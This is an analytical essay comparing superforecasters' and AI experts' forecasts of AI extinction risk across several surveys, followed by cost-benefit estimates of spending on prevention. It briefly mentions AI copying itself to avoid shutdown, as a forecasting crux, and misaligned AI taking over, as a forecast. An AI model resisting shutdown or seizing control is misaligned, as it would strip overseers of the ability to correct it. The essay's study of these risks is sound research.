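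The weights can matter as much as the averaging rule. Equal weights count each group the same regardless of size. Counting every person equally would give the 88 superforecasters three times the weight of the 29 AI experts, and the compromise would fall to 1.03% with ordinary averaging or 0.64% with log-odds. The organisers did not recruit the two groups in proportion to anything, so the headcounts are a poor reason to prefer the lower numbers.

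## Do other studies find a gap of the same size?

Later studies have found gaps much larger and much smaller than the tournament's, and on one question the superforecasters were more worried than the experts. Each study used different participants, a different outcome or both, so none exactly repeats the comparison between 0.38% and 3%.

### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out where they differ. The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two specialists, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned participants.

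The main question was about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is broader than extinction in the XPT because it includes, for example, a permanent fall in the population to half a million.

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The table shows both questions alongside the tournament's.

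| Question | Superforecasters or sceptics | AI experts or concerned | Point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.09 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.81 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
| Severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

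At the end of the project, the gap in percentage points between the sceptics' median and the concerned group's median was almost eight times the gap between the tournament's two groups. The ratio of the two medians was 21 times the tournament's ratio. Moving someone from the sceptics' median to the concerned group's would take 7.7 bits of evidence, compared with three bits for the two groups in the tournament.

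This study's organisers looked for people who disagreed strongly, so the distance between the two sides depends on how hard they looked and doesn't show that the tournament understated the gap. Similarly, someone who compared male basketball players with female gymnasts would learn very little about the usual difference in height between men and women.

One could produce nearly the same gap from the tournament's AI experts alone. If most of their answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, roughly as titotal's histogram shows, the 11 most worried would have a median of about 25% and the 11 least worried would have a median of about 0.25%. These medians differ by more than 24 percentage points and a factor of 100.

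Selection seems to have lowered the sceptics' median and raised the concerned group's. The sceptics' final median was about a third of the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, even though they were forecasting a broader outcome, which should have made it higher. The concerned group's final median was almost seven times the AI experts' 3%.

The project is more useful for showing how a large gap changes under discussion. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The gap shrank on every scale, though many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the arguments they had heard. The concerned group's median forecast fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 points, though in relative terms each changed by a fifth.

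Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the pair of participants they used as typical.

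The two sides were much closer on severe harm within a thousand years. The gap was half as large in percentage points as for existential catastrophe, and a twelfth as large in log-odds. But that question allowed more time and counted milder outcomes, so we can't tell from the medians how much each change narrowed the gap. The longer period must explain some of the narrowing, because the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

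If the risk were the same every year and added up to 30% over a thousand years, it would come to about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is far below that. They may have expected most of the harm to come after 2100, or thought that most of it would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

The groups hardly differed on whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If only such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe, we can divide each group's forecast by its probability of powerful AI:

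Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 22.7%

The ratio is now 170, almost the same as before. But in the survey after the tournament, the ratio was lower when participants assumed that AGI had arrived.

### A panel with a wider range of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, is a better source for estimating a typical gap. It repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, and the organisers did not recruit them for their views on extinction. But an economist on the panel may never have thought much about how an AI could kill everyone, so "expert" is a broader category here than "AI expert" in the tournament.

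LEAP's experts disagree among themselves, as the tournament's did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's first waves in 2025 found few differences between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same for the fourth wave, which covered AI research. The two groups expected similar progress on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more.

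By spring 2026 even that difference had partly reversed. In the panel's eighth wave, held in April and May, participants forecast when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI existed. AGI meant an AI system that could outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that panellists would agree on this before 2100. Assuming they did eventually agree, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

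Participants in the 2022 tournament answered a similar question about the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports answers of 1% for superforecasters and 9% for experts, a ninefold difference that is close to the ratio for extinction. The 2026 medians show no disagreement about AGI near that size, but the comparison is loose because the two surveys defined AGI differently and had different participants.

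In LEAP, the same 264 experts and superforecasters also predicted in both 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

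None of this shows that the gap on extinction has closed, because a superforecaster can expect AGI slightly sooner than an expert does and still worry about it less. The sceptics and the concerned group agreed almost perfectly about the arrival of powerful AI, but their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 167. In the eighth wave, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

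### AI catastrophe in the 2026 survey

LEAP's ninth wave, held between May 19 and June 10, 2026, asked about AI catastrophe, with the same threshold as the tournament: the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians:

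| AI catastrophe by | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |

The difference between the scenarios for 2100 is 1.69 in log-odds, almost as large as the gap of 1.84 between the tournament's two groups (9.87 percentage points, or a factor of 5.6). So the median LEAP expert would shift nearly as far after learning how fast AI progresses by 2030 as a superforecaster in the tournament would have had to shift to match the AI experts.

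The text of the institute's summary gives the superforecasters' medians for some questions in the survey but not for this one, so we cannot calculate the 2026 gap on AI catastrophe from it. We can still see where the new experts fall between the two groups from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians, with no assumption about the speed of progress. It also gives forecasts by four leading AI models, whose median is in the last column here.

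| AI catastrophe by | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 5% | 12% | 12.3% |

For 2100, the LEAP experts' 5% falls between the tournament superforecasters' median of 2.13% and the tournament AI experts' 12%. In ratio terms it is about halfway between them, since 5% is 2.3 times the superforecasters' figure and 12% is 2.4 times the LEAP experts'. In percentage points it is much closer to the superforecasters' figure (2.87 points away) than to the AI experts' (7 points away).

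If LEAP's superforecasters also gave 2.13%, the gap between the panel's two groups would be less than a third of the tournament's in percentage points, and the ratio would fall from 5.6 to 2.3. The choice of experts could explain this entire change, even if no AI specialist or superforecaster had changed their mind, because LEAP includes many people whose work has little to do with extreme risks. But the superforecasters' estimates could also have risen or fallen since 2022, and then the gap could be anything from zero to larger than before.

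The LEAP experts' median for 2030 is almost the same as the tournament AI experts', but it covers about four and a half years of risk rather than about eight, so it works out to a higher risk per year.

The new experts seem even less alarmed about catastrophe from any cause. They gave it a 10% chance by 2100, compared with 9% from the tournament's superforecasters and 20% from its experts.

The AI models' forecasts are very close to those of the tournament's AI experts. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but on questions whose answers could be checked. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of five, so switching models can change the answer about as much as switching between the tournament's groups.

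*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the percentages LEAP gives for each scenario are not probabilities, so they can't be used to combine the slow and rapid forecasts. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. In 2025 the average expert's answers were 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. Someone who was nearly certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute has since corrected its wording.

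### Smaller disasters

The ninth wave also included a question about a much less extreme outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' median was eight percentage points lower than the superforecasters', whereas in the tournament it was higher. The experts' figure is 0.89 times the superforecasters' and 0.36 units lower in log-odds.

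Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Many expected it to involve a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an event killing 50 people would happen by 2050, and a 2% chance that a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, would. These forecasts imply about a 3% chance of the catastrophe if the smaller event happens. If the superforecasters still held the tournament's median of 0.73% for catastrophe by 2050, their forecasts would imply a 1% chance. They would then give the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, and the catastrophe less than half the experts' probability.

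Measured as a ratio, the tournament's gap was also smaller for catastrophe than for extinction. The LEAP result fits that pattern, though it involves different people and an earlier date as well as a milder outcome.

Research on AI and biology may be another example. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has described superforecasters and specialists as relatively aligned on this subject. In the tournament, the two groups differed a hundredfold on the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens.

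### Earlier estimates from other groups

The often-cited figure of 5% for AI researchers' view of extinction risk comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in any of six leading AI journals and conferences during the previous year. They are a much broader group than the tournament's 29 AI experts and, unlike those experts, did not have to spend four months on the subject to take part.

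The researchers asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

That median falls between the tournament AI experts' 6% before discussion and their 3% at the end. But the survey question had no deadline, and it included futures in which people survive without control over their future. Both differences should raise the answers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gave some participants a version limited to the next 100 years, which is closer to the tournament's question.

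The survey did not include superforecasters as a separate group, so it cannot be used on its own to measure the gap. Its 5% is 4.62 percentage points higher than the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, or about 13 times as high, but an unknown part of this difference comes from differences in question wording.

The survey does support one finding from the tournament, that AI specialists disagree widely. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If forecasts in the tournament were spread as evenly as titotal's histogram suggests, about nine of the 29 AI experts (31%) put the risk at 10% or higher.

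Grace and colleagues' questions about timing show how much wording can matter within a single group. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. These events are very similar, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart, far more than the three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

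The choice of sample can matter just as much. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer before the event in the 40% to 60% range. At the midpoint of 50%, the audience's median was 45 percentage points above the AI researchers', ten times as high, and 2.94 units higher in log-odds. This gap is larger than the tournament's on all three scales, although it does not involve superforecasters. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, more than two years after the researchers were surveyed.

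Good forecasters do not always give low estimates either. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong competitive record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Their figure is 66 times the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% and more than eight times the AI experts' 3%. The tournament asked a different question, but if Samotsvety had represented forecasters there and given the same answer, the result would have been that forecasters were much more worried than AI experts.

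But Samotsvety's members were forecasting an AI takeover, which might not kill everyone. A 25% chance of takeover is compatible with a 3% chance of extinction from AI if about one takeover in eight kills everyone, and with a 0.38% chance if about one in 66 does. Most of the difference between the forecasts could therefore be due to their being about different outcomes. Samotsvety's members may also have been unusually worried, just as the 2023 sceptics were unusually calm.

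### Using the 2022 medians today

The tournament's forecasters did not expect AI to improve as fast as it has. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions with known outcomes in 2025, four of them concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results that occurred:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
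|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. On average, the experts gave the actual results 2.5 times as much probability.

Across all 38 questions, though, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance. One reason is that the experts made larger mistakes about climate technology. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million.

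Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that now have answers was almost uncorrelated with their views of the long-run risks, so there is no obvious way to correct the 0.38% or the 3% by giving more weight to the most accurate participants.

Forecasts made since the tournament have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including some he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mathematics was the clearest case. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first LEAP waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September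 2026.

The two groups' medians of 0.38% and 3% date from October 2022, when most participants expected slower AI progress than has occurred since. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts' forecasts of catastrophe were about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the tournament's participants think about the risk in the same way, many would give higher figures now.

That would change the gap even if both groups reacted equally. If the surprises tripled the odds that everyone gave to extinction from AI, the superforecasters' median would rise to 1.1% and the AI experts' to 8.5%. The gap in percentage points would grow from 2.62 to 7.4, while the log-odds gap would stay at 2.09 and the ratio would fall only slightly, to 7.5.

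If the superforecasters, who had been more surprised, tripled their odds and the AI experts raised theirs by half, the medians would be 1.1% and 4.4%. The ratio would halve to about 3.9, but the gap in percentage points would grow to 3.3, so whether the groups had moved closer together would depend on the scale used.

Both examples are guesses, because nobody has asked those people again. Their forecasts would not necessarily have risen. The LEAP experts gave lower forecasts for 2050 and 2100 than the tournament's AI experts did, despite three and a half more years of fast progress. But the two groups are mostly different people, and the tournament's AI experts might have raised their own forecasts.

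No one appears to have published a newer median for extinction from AI by 2100 from a broad group of superforecasters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues studied that outcome in *Conditional Trees*, but they aimed to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They developed those questions in interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters. The closest thing to an update is the sceptics' 0.12%, which dates from spring 2023, covers a slightly wider outcome and comes from a group chosen for their scepticism.

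## Would both estimates justify large spending on prevention?

Both estimates would justify large spending on prevention under the accounting methods that governments already use, as long as something can reduce the risk. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, removing a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is worth about $10 billion to the United States. If the AI experts' 3% is right, it is worth about $80 billion. But nobody has shown that any programme would reduce the risk by that much.

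### Putting a price on a small risk

Governments often pay to save lives without knowing whose they will be. A crash barrier will probably save someone, and officials have to decide how much that is worth before they build it. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $7 million the value of a statistical life.

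Researchers can estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them, or by looking at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. At 3% a year, $100 in ten years counts as $74 today, and at 7% it counts as $51.

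Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They propose a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and estimate that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the sum for the United States is:

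Reduction in each American's risk of death: 0.1 points × 5/9 = 0.055 points

American lives saved on average: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

Value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion

Value after ten years' discounting at 7%: $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans who are alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. That matters to Shulman and Thornley because a better-known argument for preventing extinction relies on the value of all the people who might live in the future. Taken seriously, that argument could justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject the argument.

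This is a good argument for the package, but a weaker one for spending on AI in particular. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of costs, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for pandemic defences. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which it may be for all three dangers together. But the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at only 0.03%, so on that estimate nothing done this decade could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points before then.

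### The tournament's figures in dollars

Rose Hadshar applied the same method to the superforecasters' medians in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post that Hadshar describes as unpolished and unchecked. Hadshar calculates 39.3 million expected deaths worldwide from AI extinction by 2100. This is more than the 30 million in the earlier comparison of scales because Hadshar multiplies the 0.38% median by the projected 2100 population of about 10.3 billion, rather than the 2022 population of eight billion.

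About 1.5 million of those expected deaths are American. Hadshar then works out what it would be worth to the US government to remove 1% of the risk, which means lowering it from 0.38% to 0.3762%:

Lives saved on average: 1% × 1.5 million = 15,000

Value at $7 million each: $105 billion

Value after 78 years' discounting at 3%: $10.5 billion

Hadshar did not repeat the extinction calculation with the AI experts' 3% forecast. Because every step is a multiplication, using that forecast makes each result 7.9 times as large. Expected deaths rise to about 310 million, and the value of removing 1% of the risk rises to about $83 billion.

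The discount rate affects the value more than the choice of group does. At 7%, which some US agencies also have to use, the value falls to about $0.5 billion with the superforecasters' forecast and $4 billion with the experts'. Changing the rate from 3% to 7% divides the value by almost 20, while replacing the experts' forecast with the superforecasters' divides it by 7.9. Hadshar chose 3% because many people regard 7% as too high.

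Multiplying by 7.9 also understates how far apart the two groups are in dollars. Hadshar discounts every death as if it happened in 2100, but the AI experts expected much more of the danger before 2050 than the superforecasters did. Suppose we discount the risk up to 2050 from that year and only the remainder from 2100:

Superforecasters: $3.4 billion + $9.7 billion = about $13 billion

AI experts: $125 billion + $52 billion = about $177 billion

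The experts' value is now more than 13 times the superforecasters'. Like the earlier calculations for separate periods, this one treats each group's medians as one person's beliefs. The ratio is higher for a government that counts only people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley do. Few of those people will live to 2100, so most of the value comes from the earlier period, where the ratio is 37.

These sums are hard to compare with what the world spends on AI safety, because good totals are hard to find. Hadshar cites Toby Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million worldwide in 2020, which is now badly out of date. The title of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) implies that spending is too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The post takes $290 billion a year as the low end of what the United States should spend, so if the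 title is right, current spending is below about $290 million a year. The post is an AI-assisted summary, and I would treat that number as a rough indication at best.

The 2020 spending is a yearly figure, so the value of the reduction has to be converted to one too. At 3%, $10.5 billion today is equivalent to about $350 million a year until 2100, and $83 billion to $2.8 billion a year. If the superforecasters are right, and the money removed 1% of the risk, the United States alone could have spent at least seven times what the whole world spent in 2020 and still gained more than it spent. If the AI experts are right, it could have spent at least 55 times as much. Neither comparison shows that the money spent in 2020 was well used, because nobody knows what share of the risk it removed.

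### A share of the risk, or a number of points

Everything since Hadshar's calculation assumes that a measure removes a fixed share of the risk, however large the risk is. That would be roughly true of a safety test that catches one in a hundred of the AI systems that would otherwise cause extinction. If there are more such systems, the test prevents more extinctions.

By contrast, a measure that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth the same to both groups. Suppose they agree that one kind of accident has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and disagree only about the other risks from AI. Ruling out that accident lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points on either estimate, though this is about a quarter of the risk that the superforecasters see and a thirtieth of the risk that the experts see.

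The table uses Hadshar's assumptions, with all the deaths in 2100.

| What the measure removes | Value to the US at 0.38% | Value to the US at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the risk | $10.5 billion | $83 billion |
| 10% of the risk | $105 billion | $830 billion |
| 0.01 percentage points | $28 billion | $28 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $276 billion | $276 billion |
| 0.5 percentage points | impossible | $1.4 trillion |

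The fixed-point argument fails in the last row. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% cannot believe that any measure will lower it by 0.5 points. More generally, people who think the risk is small will usually also expect a given programme to lower it by fewer points. Advocates who say that the size of the risk doesn't matter because a measure "cuts the risk by a tenth of a point" may have assumed a fairly high risk when they estimated that reduction.

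### Jones's model of how much to spend

The calculations so far give the value of reducing the risk, but not how much money it would take to reduce it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to estimate both in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with a simple calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. The same calculation gives $38,000 for a 0.38% risk and $300,000 for a 3% risk, if the danger is immediate and the payment removes all of it.

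Spending will not remove all of it, so Jones adds a formula for how the risk falls. Rewritten in terms of the total spent, it is:

remaining risk = starting risk × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ʸ]

Here φ is the share of the risk that money could remove, ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove, and y is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. Jones sets both φ and ξ at one half. In the main version, the danger arrives once, after ten years, and people decide what fraction of their income to give up each year until then. They stop when giving up another dollar would hurt them more than the extra safety would help. The model includes no value for future generations.

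The optimal spending depends heavily on the starting risk. The rows for 0.38% and 3% below come from solving the paper's equation using the tournament's medians as the starting risk, and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Risk within ten years, with no spending | Optimal spending each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing | 0.1% |
| 0.38% | 5.3% of GDP | 0.32% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.39% |
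| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 1.20% |
| 3% | 27% of GDP | 1.7% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including a starting risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and says this is far more than anyone spends now.

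The table can't be applied directly to either group's forecasts, because the tournament's figures cover 78 years and Jones's cover ten, though at face value it suggests that both groups should want to spend enormous sums. Jones also has a version of the model with a 20-year wait, which is closer to the tournament's forecasts for 2050. Solving that version gives spending of about 11% of GDP for the experts' 1.1% risk estimate and zero for the superforecasters' 0.03%.

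A more basic problem with the percentages is that the equation appears to count the safety that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of the cost. In the main version, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at the GDP of $85,000 per person that Jones uses. This lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. If the equation counted all ten years of cost, the recommended spending would be zero for any risk below about 2.4%, and 2.7% of GDP for a risk of 3%.

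I wouldn't take those corrected numbers too seriously either, because they depend on a guess about how effectively spending reduces the risk. With φ and ξ at one half, removing the first 1% of the risk costs the United States more than $800 billion. By Hadshar's method, that is about ten times what the reduction is worth on the experts' forecast, and 80 times what it is worth on the superforecasters'. If removing 1% cost $5 billion instead, it would be worth much more than it cost on the experts' forecast and about twice its cost on the superforecasters'. Neither Jones nor anyone else has data from which to estimate this cost. I take from the paper the simple calculation at the start and the finding that low risks combined with ineffective measures can make the right amount of spending zero.

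### How the participants would divide the money

The tournament's participants also said how they would allocate resources themselves. Hadshar reports that the organisers surveyed them before and after the tournament, asking how they would divide an extra $10,000 between different existential risks, how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody in the world were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

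Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing the $50 billion in the survey after the tournament.

Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded at the time. The first two questions are about adding to the world's existing spending, little of which went to AI. The third assumes no existing spending, so AI's underfunding is no reason to favor it. The wording may also have mattered. The $10,000 was for "X-risk avoidance", while the $50 billion was for catastrophic risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Neither explanation is complete, since the same group had put AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament.

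These answers are good evidence that a forecast of 0.38% is compatible with making AI a priority. But we can't infer from them that the superforecasters wanted a large budget, because they had to divide $50 billion among several dangers and could not answer that, for example, $40 billion of it should go to hospitals.

### What if nothing removes even 1%?

Hadshar's calculation gives the value of a 1% reduction in the risk, if someone can achieve one. Hadshar thinks that worthwhile measures probably exist, but does not name any or estimate their effect. If nothing can reduce the risk, spending on prevention is a waste whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

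Supporters of spending can reply that the reduction does not have to be certain, or as large as 1%. A research programme with a one in ten chance of removing a tenth of the risk removes 1% of it on average. A programme that costs $1 billion only has to remove about 0.1% of the risk superforecasters estimate, or 0.012% of the risk experts estimate, to pay for itself. Both are a reduction of about 1 in 276,000 in the chance of extinction.

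I think a threshold this low is a reason for suspicion. No experiment could detect a change of 1 in 276,000 in the chance of human extinction, so a supporter of almost any programme can claim to have reduced the risk by that much, and an opponent can equally claim that the programme increases it by the same amount. For example, a safety technique might lead a company to release a dangerous system that it would otherwise have kept back. The low threshold therefore supports spending on a programme only if there is reason to expect its good effects to outweigh its bad ones.

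The forecasts already include some prevention, which complicates the question. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example that if we were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the chance of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Some of the tournament's teams gave the growth of AI safety research and the prospect of effective regulation as reasons for a low forecast. For anyone who accepted those arguments, 0.38% is the risk that remains after a good deal of prevention, and abandoning that work would raise it. The existing work could then be worth much more than 0.38% suggests, though additional work might not be.

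### Other claims on the same money

A measure that passes the test may still not be worth funding, because other measures pass it too. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society can be wrong to prevent both of two catastrophes even if it would be right to prevent either one alone.

In Martin and Pindyck's example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. If the other will still happen, people would give up to 40% to prevent one, so preventing either looks worthwhile. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because each sacrifice hurts more when they have less left. A standard formula for wellbeing, in which numbers closer to zero are better, gives −5 if people prevent neither, −4.73 if they prevent both and −4.62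 if they prevent just one.

In the same example, the second catastrophe strengthens the case for preventing the first. People would give up 40% to avoid the first when the second is also coming, but only 33% if the first were the only one. The second makes the future poorer, so whatever people can save for it is more valuable. This doesn't apply to extinction. A second danger that might kill everyone makes preventing the first slightly less useful, because the people saved may die anyway.

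How much this matters for AI depends on how much is spent. Martin and Pindyck note that the ordinary test works well when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. Hadshar's $10.5 billion is about 0.03% of a year's US GDP, and even the $83 billion for the experts' forecast is less than 0.3%. A government could pay either without making its citizens noticeably poorer. But a country that spent Jones's 15.8% of GDP on AI risk every year would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on pandemics.

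If the superforecasters are right, removing 1% of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is worth $11 billion to the United States by Hadshar's method, slightly more than removing 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. A government that can afford only one of these should ask which is cheaper to achieve.

Spending on prevention is harder to justify for charities than for the US government. A reader of Hadshar's post points out that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for about $5,000, far less than the US figure of $7 million. Applying the US figure to everyone in the world, Hadshar values a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction from AI at $274.5 billion. At $5,000 a life, the same reduction is worth about $200 million on the superforecasters' forecast and $1.5 billion on the experts'. A donor who could otherwise buy mosquito nets should therefore require far more risk reduction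 per dollar from an AI programme than the US government would.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole calculation at its first step, the probability estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and how the frequency falls with size, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing.

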